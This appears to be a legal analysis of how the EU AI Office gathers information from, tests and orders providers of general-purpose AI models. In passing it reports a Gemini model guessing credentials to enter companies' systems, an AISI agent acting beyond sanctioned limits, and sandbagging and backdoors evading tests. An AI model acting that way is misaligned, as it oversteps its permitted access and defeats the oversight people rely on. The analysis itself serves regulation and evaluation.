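The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026, three weeks after Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies. Soares reports that the model had guessed login credentials that it treated as within the scope of its test.

The Commission lists three subjects for the meeting: incidents in which developers lost control of models, the monitorability of models, and recursive self-improvement. Monitorability is how well people can follow what a model is doing and why, for example by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems help build more capable successors, which then speed up the next round of development. Both affect the risk of losing control, because a developer is less able to stop a model it cannot follow, and faster development leaves less time to notice problems.

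The Commission's page on the panel gives no conclusions from the meeting. The panel met again on 23 November, in person for the first time, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

There is no public sign that the panel has issued a qualified alert, at the October meeting or at any other time. The Commission's page, last updated on 5 November, mentions none. This is weak evidence, because the panel regulation does not list alerts among the documents that the secretariat must publish. It requires the panel's opinions and recommendations to be published, with exceptions for trade secrets, confidential business information and the EU's strategic interests. The AI Office could therefore have received an alert and closed it without the public knowing.

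## Requests for information and documents

Complaints and expert alerts can help the Commission identify possible problems, but the company that made a model holds most of the evidence about it. Article 91 lets the Commission request that evidence from the provider. It does not let officials search an office or copy a server, so the power is useful only if providers are required to respond and to tell the truth.

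### What the Commission may ask for, and from whom

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request documents and information from a provider even if it does not suspect a breach. It can request the documentation that the provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, such as the model's technical documentation, records of adversarial tests and files on serious incidents. It can also request "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" with the Act. For example, it could ask when a company first knew that a training run would exceed 10^25 operations, which matters for the duty to notify in Article 52.

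The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. It must also mention the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The provider or its representative must answer the request. If the provider is a company, the answer must come from the people who can represent it under the law or its statutes. Lawyers can reply on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they send.

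Article 91 allows the Commission to request information only from the model's provider, not from others such as the cloud company that stores the model or an outside firm that tested it. The Commission also has no express power to make a model provider preserve evidence, although the AI Office can order companies to retain data and documents under the new Article 75a(6) for the AI systems it supervises. A model provider that routinely deletes its access logs after 90 days may therefore no longer have them when a request arrives.

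The dispute over unreleased models also affects this power. A company that already sells a model in the EU would find it hard to refuse questions about an internal one, because the Commission can ask how the two are related when checking whether the Article 55 duties applied.

### Informal questions and structured dialogue

An informal question is one that the AI Office asks without invoking Article 91, for example during a technical compliance dialogue. No provision of the Act sets a fine merely for leaving such a question unanswered. But Article 53(3) requires providers to cooperate with the Commission, and the Future of Life Institute thinks it "highly plausible" that the Commission could fine a breach of that duty. A provider that ignored every informal approach for months would therefore risk a fine.

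The Commission may also send a formal request when a developer does not answer an informal question. In August 2026, it contacted developers that had not replied to its informal questions about copyright, according to Euractiv. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent formal requests to the two companies after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

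The law is less clear about a false answer to an informal question. *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider that failed to comply with a request "pursuant to Article 91, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The second half does not repeat the reference to Article 91, so the Commission could argue that it covers any false statement to officials. A provider could reply that the two halves should be read together and that a penalty needs a clear legal basis. The provider's argument is especially strong for incomplete answers, because a conversation has no fixed list of questions to show what is missing.

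The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider under Article 91(2) before it sends a request, but the provider has no right to insist on one. The talks can help both sides, since officials may not know what records a company keeps or what it calls them. An invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can impose a fine, as does a formal request.

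### Does a provider have to answer a formal request?

In EU competition law, the Commission can ask a company for information either by simple request or by decision (Article 18 of Regulation 1/2003). The company does not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. If the Commission requires the information by decision, it can also fine the company for an incomplete reply or for not replying.

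The AI Act has contained a similar distinction since July 2026, but only for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new Article 75a(3), under which a simple request must state that the company has "no obligation to provide the information requested". A decision must instead state the company's right to go to the EU's Court of Justice.

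Article 91, which covers models, does not distinguish between simple requests and requests that a company must answer. Yet the AI Office titled its first formal letters to model providers, dated 24 August 2026, "Simple request for information". Mätzler comments in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the request was less simple than its title. A competition lawyer who read only the title would conclude that the company was free not to reply.

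A company can probably be fined for not answering an Article 91 request. Article 101(1)(b) expressly allows a fine for failing to comply with such a request. It also allows a fine for an incomplete answer, which competition law does not allow after a simple request. It would be strange if a company could be fined for answering incompletely but not for refusing to answer at all. The legislators also provided for voluntary requests in Article 75a but not in Article 91.

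The statement in Article 91(5) that the provider "shall supply the information requested" is weaker evidence than it seems. Regulation 1/2003 uses almost the same words about the people who reply on a company's behalf, and that wording covers both simple requests and decisions.

A provider that did not reply would have a reasonable defence against a fine, which requires intention or negligence. Like the competition rule on simple requests, Article 91(4) requires the Commission's letter to warn about fines for bad answers but not about fines for silence. A provider that received a letter called a "simple request", with no warning about silence, could say it had reasonably assumed that a reply was optional.

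This may explain the procedure that Euractiv describes, in which the Commission sends a new request if a company does not reply, and the company risks a fine only after that. Neither Article 91 nor Article 101 requires a second letter. But if the Commission stated clearly in a second letter that the company must reply, the company would find it much harder to plead a misunderstanding, and the letter would help the Commission show that a fine was proportionate. The fine would still not be automatic, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response.

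The table compares the consequences of each kind of question.

| Kind of question | Fine for silence | Fine for an incorrect or misleading answer | Fine for an incomplete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal question to a model provider | Not for silence alone | Arguable | Doubtful |
| Article 91 request to a model provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simple request about an AI system | No | Yes | Unclear |
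| Decision about an AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simple request in a competition case | No | Yes | No |
| Decision in a competition case | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entry is "unclear" because two of the new articles differ. Article 75a(3) mentions fines only for incorrect or misleading replies to a simple request, while Article 75c(4) also mentions incomplete ones.

It is also uncertain whether a provider could challenge an Article 91 request in court before answering it. The EU courts review acts that have binding legal effects, and an Article 91 request appears to have them because a company can be fined for ignoring it. However, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for model evaluations and fines, uses the word "decision" for the Commission's requests for access to a model but never for its requests for information. If the courts held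 that an Article 91 request was only a preparatory step, a provider that considered a question unlawful would have to refuse to answer and then contest the fine.

### Necessity and time limits

The Commission can ask for additional information only if it is necessary to assess compliance. Article 78(2) is stricter and limits authorities to data that is "strictly necessary" for exercising their powers. Under this test, the Commission could probably request a security team's reports on one intrusion, but not every email the team has ever sent.

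The stated purpose matters because a court cannot judge whether the requested information is necessary without knowing what the Commission wants to find out. In 2016, the Court of Justice annulled a decision requiring the cement maker HeidelbergCement to provide information because the Commission had described the suspected infringement too vaguely. An Article 91 request does not have to allege an infringement, so the Commission may need to explain less. It would still be unwise to send a long list of questions with a purpose as general as "checking compliance with the AI Act".

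The Act sets no minimum or maximum period for answering. Under Article 13 of the procedural regulation, the Commission must consider all relevant facts and interests when setting a deadline, including the right to be heard and the need for a speedy investigation. A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline expires. The Commission then checks whether the reasons are good enough and whether the delay could harm its investigation.

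Providers might also try to rely on Article 94 of the Act, which gives them the procedural rights in Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). Under that article, an authority must normally give a company at least ten working days to comment before taking a "measure, decision or order". If this rule covered information requests, the Commission would normally have to consult the provider before sending one. That is hard to reconcile with Article 91(2), which lets the AI Office decide whether to hold talks beforehand.

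The provider must send its answer digitally with a qualified electronic signature, the EU's most secure kind. The answer counts as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement, so a provider that uploads its files on the last evening may miss the deadline. Unusable files do not count as received, but the Commission must tell the provider and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem.

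### Confidentiality

A provider cannot refuse a request just because the answer contains trade secrets. Article 78 instead requires the Commission to protect what it receives, including source code, confidential business information and information that affects national security. The Commission must also secure the data and delete it once it is no longer needed.

The AI Office may still have to share some of the information with a national authority that needs it to finish investigating a high-risk AI system. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant, and the authority must also keep it confidential.

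Once the Commission opens proceedings that may lead to a fine, it can require a company to justify each confidentiality claim, document by document, and to supply a redacted version. If the company does not do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

The main concern about giving the Commission details of how a provider protects its model is that they could leak. A full description of the defences would help someone trying to steal the model, and sending it to the Commission creates another copy to protect. The provider can rely on Article 78 to ask for a secure method of transfer, but not to withhold the description.

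### Lawyers' advice and the right not to admit a breach

Neither Article 91 nor the procedural regulation mentions legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. The EU courts have developed the rules on privilege mainly in competition cases. Those rules rest on general rights of defence, so the courts would probably apply them in cases under the AI Act too.

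In *AM&S* (1982), the Court of Justice protected communications between a company and an independent lawyer for the company's defence, if the lawyer is entitled to practise in a member state. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court confirmed that advice from in-house lawyers does not qualify. A memo from an American developer's legal department in San Francisco about whether to report an attempted theft would therefore not be protected, nor would one from an outside lawyer qualified only in California. The same memo from an independent lawyer in Brussels could be protected. Privilege covers the advice but not the underlying facts, so the company would still have to hand over its server logs.

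Companies also have a limited right not to incriminate themselves. In *Orkem* (1989), a case about a suspected cartel in the thermoplastics industry, the Court held that the Commission can compel a company to state facts and hand over documents, even if they help to prove a case against it. But the Commission cannot compel answers that would amount to admitting an infringement, because the Commission must prove the infringement. The Court therefore struck down some of the Commission's questions, including ones about the purpose of the suspected price measures. In 2021, the Court recognised a wider right to silence for individuals who face punitive sanctions but kept the narrower rule for companies.

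Under the right against self-incrimination, a provider that receives an Article 91 request must answer "Who could copy the model on 1 August?" but need not answer "Why did you fail to provide adequate cybersecurity?" The right is less useful here than in a cartel case, because a provider that has to demonstrate alternative means of compliance cannot do so by staying silent.

### What counts as incorrect, incomplete or misleading

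The Act does not define "incorrect", "incomplete" or "misleading". In their ordinary sense, an answer is incorrect if it states something false, incomplete if it omits something the request asked for, and misleading if it gives a false impression, even if every sentence in it is true.

In a 2017 merger case, the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving incorrect or misleading information about its purchase of WhatsApp. Facebook had told officials in 2014 that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically, although its staff knew that this was technically possible. The Commission imposed the fine despite concluding that the false information had not affected its approval of the merger. If it took the same approach under the AI Act, it could fine a provider for a misleading answer without showing that the answer had changed the result of an inquiry.

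Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently. A provider that checked its records carefully and still made a mistake should therefore have a defence, particularly if it corrected the mistake quickly. That defence should not be available to a provider that let its press office guess at technical details.

### A worked example: protecting a model's weights

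Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the first requests were mainly about how companies prevent "humans or AI" from stealing a model. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without its developer's permission.

Suppose the Commission sends an Article 91 request to a provider with a systemic-risk model on the EU market. To assess the provider's cybersecurity under Article 55, it asks for a list of every person and automated system that could read the model's weights in the past three months. It also asks for all reports of security tests from the past year and an account of any attempts to copy the weights. The provider has four weeks to respond.

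In a complete answer, the company lists 140 employees, 12 contractors and three AI coding agents. It sends both of its test reports and describes one failed attempt at theft. One of the tests found a serious weakness that took five months to fix. The company has complied with the request, so the Commission cannot fine it under Article 101(1)(b). But the Commission can use the report on the weakness as evidence that the company's cybersecurity was inadequate, and can then require improvements or seek a fine for breaching Article 55. The company cannot rely on *Orkem* to withhold that report, because the report is an existing document about facts.

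A company might answer a request by listing its employees but leaving out its contractors, and by sending only the more favourable of two test reports. If it explains before the deadline that it needs two more weeks to collect the contractors' records, the Commission could grant an extension. If it instead presents the answer as complete, it risks a fine for acting negligently, or intentionally if someone deliberately held back the second report. The Commission can send a further request. It may also be able to test the model itself under Article 92, which allows an evaluation when the information gathered under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance.

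The company gives a misleading answer when it writes that "every employee needs a physical security key to read the weights". This is true, but it omits the three coding agents, which can read the weights with a stored password. An official would reasonably conclude that reading the weights always requires a key. The Commission can fine the company for the misleading answer, whether or not its security also breached Article 55. If the Commission had relied on that answer to close proceedings, it could reopen them under Article 6(2) of the procedural regulation.

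## Testing a model: when the AI Office may do it and what access it can demand

Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model directly and lets the Commission demand the access needed to do so. A provider's documents record which tests the company ran and what it found, but the Office cannot determine from them whether those tests were good enough or what the model would do in other tests.

### The two grounds for an evaluation

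The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation:

- **Compliance.** The AI Office may assess whether a provider meets its obligations under the Act "where the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient". This ground covers any general-purpose model.
- **Systemic risk.** The AI Office may investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. This ground covers only systemic-risk models.

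The words "in particular" mean that the AI Office does not need an alert and could also act on an incident report or a news story. If a provider disputes that its model carries systemic risk, the AI Office can rely on the compliance ground instead, because the Act requires providers to notify such models.

The AI Office must consult the AI Board before testing a model on either ground. The Board can advise against a test but cannot veto it. Article 92 sets no deadline for the Board's advice, so the delay in an urgent case depends on how fast the Board responds.

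Before the Commission requests access, the AI Office may also open a structured dialogue with the provider to ask about its internal testing and safeguards. The Commission left this step optional, although BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted it to be compulsory because the provider's answers might make a test unnecessary.

### Is testing a last resort?

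CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer and internet companies, argued that the Commission should demand access to a model only as a last resort. The compliance ground partly supports this, because it requires the Commission to have first tried to gather information under Article 91 and found the result insufficient.

But the Commission does not have to try anything else first, such as a second request or an order to comply. Information can also be "insufficient" even if the provider hid nothing. For example, a company might submit a complete and honest report concluding that its model cannot help an amateur make a pathogen. If the company's testers used clumsy prompts, that conclusion could still be wrong, and officials may have no way to find out except by running better tests.

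The systemic-risk ground contains no such condition, so the AI Office could test a model without first requesting information. This makes sense for a risk the provider has not noticed, because its files would contain nothing about it. The strict necessity test in Article 78(2) still applies, however, and under the general EU principle of proportionality, a court would ask whether a milder measure would have worked. The Commission therefore needs a reason for not relying on documents, but it does not have to exhaust that option first.

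A provider might complain that this makes the condition on the compliance ground meaningless for the most capable models. The Article 55 duties concern systemic risk, so officials can easily turn a question about compliance ("Did the company test properly for cyberattack skills?") into one about risk ("Can the model carry out a cyberattack?"). The first question is about the company's conduct and the second is about the model, and the Commission must state the purpose and reasons of its request. But Article 92 does not prevent the Commission from using the results of a risk investigation as evidence of a breach. A cautious Commission would send an Article 91 request first and then cite both grounds.

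### What the Commission can demand

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the details are in Articles 2 to 4 of the procedural regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026. The enforcement powers had begun eight days earlier.

The Commission requests access by a decision, which must specify the technical means, tools, components, conditions and time limit. Under Article 92(4), the request must also state the fines for failing to provide access. Because the request is a decision, the provider can challenge it in the EU courts, but must comply in the meantime unless a court suspends it.

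The European Commission lists these forms of access in Article 2(2) of the regulation:

- access through an API
- internal access, which the regulation does not define but which presumably means the company's own tools for running the model
- the source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- access to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model is working, which could include its intermediate calculations and its settings

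The access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. It "may include but is not limited to" every level of access that the provider gives its employees. If a company's safety researchers can run a model that never refuses a request, the Commission can ask for the same model. The Commission can also ask for access that employees do not have, so a company cannot defeat a test by withholding a tool from its own staff.

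The provider must ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede an appropriate evaluation. Technical constraints could include a limit of a thousand prompts a day, or a filter that blocks every biology question during a test of biological knowledge. Other constraints might include terms of use that forbid attempts to break the model's safeguards. The decision can also set minimum requirements for performance, response time and throughput (the amount of text the model can process in a given period).

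The Commission may require the provider to switch off logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, argues that a company that could read the test questions might adapt the model's behaviour to them. In a similar case, Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

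For some tests, the AI Office needs nothing from the provider. It can open an account with a public chatbot, and if the provider has published its model's weights, officials can download them and study or alter the model. They would need a decision only for what the provider has not released, such as earlier versions from training. The Act does not define "evaluation", so it is unclear whether testing without a decision counts as one that requires the Board's advice.

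### Who may carry out the tests

The Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf. It normally publishes a call for expressions of interest, and can use the responses to build a standing list of experts it can appoint later without a new selection. It can also hire experts through a procurement procedure, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. CCIA Europe objected to direct appointments because the panel also warns the AI Office about models, so a member who voted for an alert could end up testing whether it was justified.

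Article 68(2) of the Act requires experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. To assess their independence, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's earlier appointments as an evaluator for the Commission, and any contracts with the provider concerned "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert must declare their interests.

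The regulation treats these ties as factors to weigh, so none of them is automatically disqualifying. A testing firm might therefore work for one AI company in the spring and evaluate a competitor's model in the autumn. Uuk contrasts this with the European Medicines Agency, which bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years. But he recognises that few people can do this work and that many of them learned it at AI companies. He therefore proposed disregarding past ties until August 2028 and applying stricter rules afterwards. He also proposed that, from the start, experts be banned from joining a provider for 12 months after an appointment. The final regulation contains no such ban, so an expert could test a company's model in June and take a job there in July, though they would still have to keep the company's secrets.

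Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has, or can use, adequate information security protocols. The expert must then maintain appropriate protocols throughout the appointment. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to make verified security an express condition of appointment, but the final text does not require this.

A provider can submit reasoned observations if it thinks an expert lacks the required independence or competence. This right to object is weak, because the Commission may dismiss the expert on this basis only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" the point, and the regulation does not pause the evaluation while the Commission considers them. The clause on dismissal also cites the wrong paragraph for these observations (4 instead of 5), though a court would probably treat this as a drafting error.

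### What changed after the consultation

The Commission consulted on a draft of the regulation from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The table compares that draft with the final text. Its description of the draft comes from PPC Land (2026), Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* and the consultation responses.

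| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Final text of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Link between access and purpose | None stated in the article on access | Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
| Employees' access | May include all levels | May include all levels but is "not limited to" them |
| Logging | Provider may have to "disable and remove" it | Provider may have to disable it |
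| Timing | Timely and effective access | Access without undue delay and within a set time limit |
| Sharing live data | Commission sets the method | Commission may first invite the provider to suggest other methods |
| Experts' past contracts | Previous 12 months | At least the previous 12 months |
| Experts' declarations of interest | Not required | Required |
| Provider's objections to an expert | No formal route | Reasoned observations |

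Companies won more changes to the procedure than to the powers themselves. BSA had asked the Commission to remove access to source code, weights and employee-level tools, and to let officials inspect the system state but not modify it. The Commission kept all four powers. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, proposed limiting access to what was "necessary and proportionate", but the Commission chose the looser word "appropriate". The difference may be small in court, because the principle of proportionality applies whether or not the regulation repeats it.

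The change on logging helps providers because a company that only has to disable its logs can turn them back on when the test ends. Removing them from a large computer system could leave gaps in its security for some time.

### Which access answers which question

Researchers debated what access outside testers need well before the regulation existed. Proposals from 2022 and 2023 for "structured access" would have let outsiders study a model through a controlled interface without receiving a copy. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that testers who see only a model's outputs cannot audit it rigorously. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work and distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access lets a tester send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access also lets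 the tester see part of the model's internal workings and fine-tune it, which means training it further on the tester's own data. White-box access lets the tester see all of the model's internal calculations and change them.

The version of the model tested matters as much as the depth of access. Testing the released version through an ordinary API shows what a customer can get out of it. If the tester obtains a working method of attack, the risk is plain, but a failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused, or that a separate filter blocked the answer.

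To tell these apart, a tester needs access to the model without its safeguards. Developers often have a "helpful-only" version, which has not learned to refuse harmful requests, and they can switch off the filters around it. Suppose the released version completes 2 of 50 dangerous tasks and the unguarded version completes 40. The model itself is then dangerous, and public safety depends on how hard the safeguards are to break. If the unguarded version completes only 3, the safeguards matter much less. Testing the unguarded version also helps show how dangerous a stolen model would be, because somebody who steals the weights can remove the safeguards.

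Uuk asked the Commission to state explicitly that it can demand versions of a model without safeguards. The final text does not mention them, but where such a version exists, the rule against constraints that impede a test should usually be enough to obtain it. It is less clear that the Commission could make a company create one, since Article 92(3) grants access to a model, not to one the company would first have to build. Evaluators with access to the weights could remove the safeguards themselves by fine-tuning the model.

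Some questions about a model are hard to answer from its outputs, even when its safeguards are off. A model may perform badly on purpose because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call sandbagging. METR, which evaluates AI models, acknowledged that its 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", as Uuk notes. A model may also have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. A tester who does not know the trigger could send millions of prompts without finding the backdoor.

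Deeper access helps with both problems. The reasoning a model writes out before answering can show whether it failed or held back, and testers can read it without seeing the model's internals. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses. With white-box access, testers can alter the model's internal state and see whether a suppressed ability appears. According to Charnock and colleagues, such methods can uncover dangerous capabilities that tests of inputs and outputs miss completely. They make a negative result more convincing but cannot prove that a dangerous ability is absent.

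To check compliance with the cybersecurity duty, the Commission would have to examine the infrastructure that hosts the model, because the model's answers do not show who can copy its weights. In the example from the previous section, a provider failed to mention three coding agents that could read the weights. Inspecting the accounts on the provider's servers could reveal the omission.

Time also limits what testers can learn. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, while the Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In three weeks or less, testers can usually find obvious problems but cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. The procedural regulation sets no minimum or maximum length for an evaluation, so the Commission must set the length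 case by case.

Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a model with a significant jump in capabilities, and white-box access for a step change or when the decision to release depends on the result. Their scale was written for tests that companies arrange before release, but it would also be a sensible guide to what access is "appropriate" under the regulation.

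### An example from the United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models with developers' cooperation, published a cyberattack test of three OpenAI models on 1 December 2026. It shows how much a public evaluator can establish without examining a model's internals.

AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether a model could break into a well-protected network with "no intentionally planted route to compromise", according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Earlier tests of this kind often contained a known weakness, but the testers did not know in advance whether there was a way into Zero Energy.

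*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the design of the test. AISI worked with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the network's security. The network had separate sections for office work, administration and research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and software to detect attacks on individual machines. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. AISI told the model to obtain the scrambled password, or hash, of the main administrator account in the research section, and gave it no further help.

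GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If the model's true success rate under these conditions were below about 78%, there would be less than a 5% chance of 12 successes in 12 runs.

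The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, so the five hours in Constantin's title were not typical. It used 73.1 million tokens, the small units of text that models process, and cost $168. The median run of GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. These figures cover running the models, not the work of designing the network. The Commission may need to specify throughput in an access decision, because the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra averaged about 1,300 tokens a second, and an ordinary customer account with a low limit could make such a test impossible.

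In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI test, which simulated a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported at the time that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the new result as evidence of a rapid advance since then.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Zorz reports that nobody was defending the network, that a Windows protection for login details was off for technical reasons, and that the machines lacked recent security updates. An error in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so the test is not evidence that they could have done so. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies use. But AISI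 may also have underestimated the models, because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved their performance.

AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result describes their underlying ability, not what a member of the public could do with them. The result would be strong evidence in an AI Office investigation into systemic risk, but it would not by itself prove a breach of Article 55, which allows a provider to offer a dangerous model if it has properly assessed and reduced the risks. The AI Office would have to repeat the test with the safeguards on and compare both results with the provider's risk assessment. If the provider had concluded that the model could not break into a protected network, the test would show that the assessment was wrong.

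A test like this needs enough computing capacity and a version of the model without safeguards, but not its weights. This partly supports BSA's view that controlled API access can achieve the AI Office's aims. The support is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because its failures could reflect a lack of ability, a poor test set-up or, in principle, deliberate underperformance.

### Trade secrets, theft and the burden on providers

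BSA's most serious objection is the risk of theft. It cites a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that identified 38 ways to attack a developer and steal its weights, and argues that regulators cannot demand both strict protection of the weights and access to them. But testers can access the weights without receiving a copy, by working at the developer's offices or through an interface to the model on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues recommend further precautions, such as accounts that expire automatically and access limited to what each tester needs.

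These precautions do not remove the risk. In 2024, researchers worked out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, which a grey-box tester would see. Newer methods can protect secrets by encrypting or isolating the calculations, but they are still too slow and cumbersome for routine use on large models.

BSA also points out that the Code of Practice does not require companies to give their model weights to outside evaluators. This is a weak argument against the Commission, because a voluntary code cannot limit a power that the Act grants. BSA's warning about precedent is stronger, because if the EU can demand weights, governments with weaker courts may demand them too, and no safeguard in EU law can prevent that.

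Trade secrets have more legal protection. The confidentiality rules in Article 78 bind the outside experts as well as the Commission. BSA doubts that source code would add anything to an evaluation, and for most tests of a model's abilities it probably would not. Source code could be decisive if officials suspected that the company had not implemented a safety filter it claimed to have, or that its software treated the evaluators' account differently from other users' accounts.

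Logging is harder to resolve. The AI Office does not want the company to see its test questions, but the company wants logs so it can check that nobody has misused access to its model. CCIA Europe argues that switching off the logs could conflict with the provider's cybersecurity duty under Article 55. Keeping the weights on the company's servers makes the problem worse, since the company then controls the machines that run the test. The words "to the extent necessary" leave room for a compromise in which the company continues to record which accounts connect and how much data leaves its servers, but not the prompts and answers. BSA proposed a jointly agreed logging protocol, which the regulation allows but does not require.

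Tests also use a provider's engineering time and computing capacity, and the regulation does not specify who pays for the computing. At the prices in the AISI test, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000, which is trivial for a large developer. Fine-tuning a very large model or studying its internal state would take much more computing and staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the provider appoint one person to coordinate the work.

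A test can also endanger people outside the company. AISI has published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its cyber evaluations, and in October 2026 it described changes to make its testing environment more secure. The procedural regulation requires outside experts to protect the information they receive, but it has no specific rule on containing a model that acts beyond the limits of a test. The Commission would have to cover containment in the conditions of its access decision or in its contracts with the experts.

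A provider might not control the computers that run its model. Many companies offer their models through another company's cloud, and thousands of unrelated organisations may host a model with published weights. BSA asked the Commission to limit infrastructure access to equipment that the provider owns or controls, but the final text still refers to the infrastructure "used for hosting" the model. Like Article 91, Article 92 does not bind the cloud company. If the provider's contract gives it no right to grant inspectors access, the Commission may be able to inspect only the parts of the system that the provider can reach.

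## Ordering a provider to comply or to reduce a risk

Under Article 93(1), the Commission can request "where necessary and appropriate" that a provider comply with certain duties (point (a)) or take measures to reduce a systemic risk (point (b)). Point (c) covers restriction, withdrawal and recall of the model.

### Article 55 is missing from point (a)

Point (a) of the official text of Article 93 (European Commission, *Article 93*) covers "the obligations set out in Articles 53 and 54". These are mainly the duties to document the model, respect copyright, cooperate with the authorities and, for foreign providers, appoint a representative. Point (a) does not mention Article 55. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, writes that the AI Office can require a provider to "comply with its obligations". This is a common summary, but it is too broad.

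The omission is probably deliberate. Article 91 refers to documentation under Articles 53 and 55, so the drafters named Article 55 where they wanted it to apply. Chapter V also puts Articles 53 and 54 in one section and Article 55 in another, which suggests that point (a) was meant for the ordinary duties and point (b) for systemic risk. The Commission also can't easily treat Article 55 as part of Article 53, because Article 55's duties apply "in addition to" the ordinary ones, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* shows.

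The Commission's best reply is that, under *Recital 164* (as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), compliance should be enforceable through requests for "appropriate measures", with no exception for Article 55. But the same sentence mentions risk mitigation only "in the case of identified systemic risks", which matches point (b), and a recital cannot override an article.

The Commission can still fine a provider that breaches Article 55 alone, because the European Commission's text of Article 101 covers any infringement of "the relevant provisions". It does not have to request a measure first. However, a fine punishes the breach without telling the company what to change, and how much this matters depends on the duty:

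- **Incident reports.** The Commission cannot use point (a) to make OpenAI file the missing report on the RubyGems incident. Point (b) does not fit either, because a missing report is not itself a systemic risk. The Commission can obtain the same facts with an Article 91 request.
- **Cybersecurity.** If a company takes five months to fix a serious weakness, the Commission can require better security only under point (b), after an evaluation.
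- **Model evaluation.** Point (a) helps indirectly. The technical documentation required by Article 53 must describe how the provider evaluated a systemic-risk model and what it found. A company ordered to complete that document would have to run the missing tests or admit that it had not.

The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, under Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie infringement, meaning one that the evidence supports at first sight, such as a breach of Article 55. It does not have to carry out an evaluation first. A provider would probably challenge the legal basis, because the two provisions under which the Commission adopted the regulation cover evaluations and fine proceedings and do not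 mention interim measures.

### The threshold for a mitigation request

Point (b) applies only once an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" that a model poses a systemic risk at EU level. Even a convincing qualified alert or test by another government's institute is therefore not enough, because the AI Office or its appointed experts must first evaluate the model. This evaluation can be short. Confirming a published method of breaking a model's safeguards might take only a few days, plus the time to consult the AI Board.

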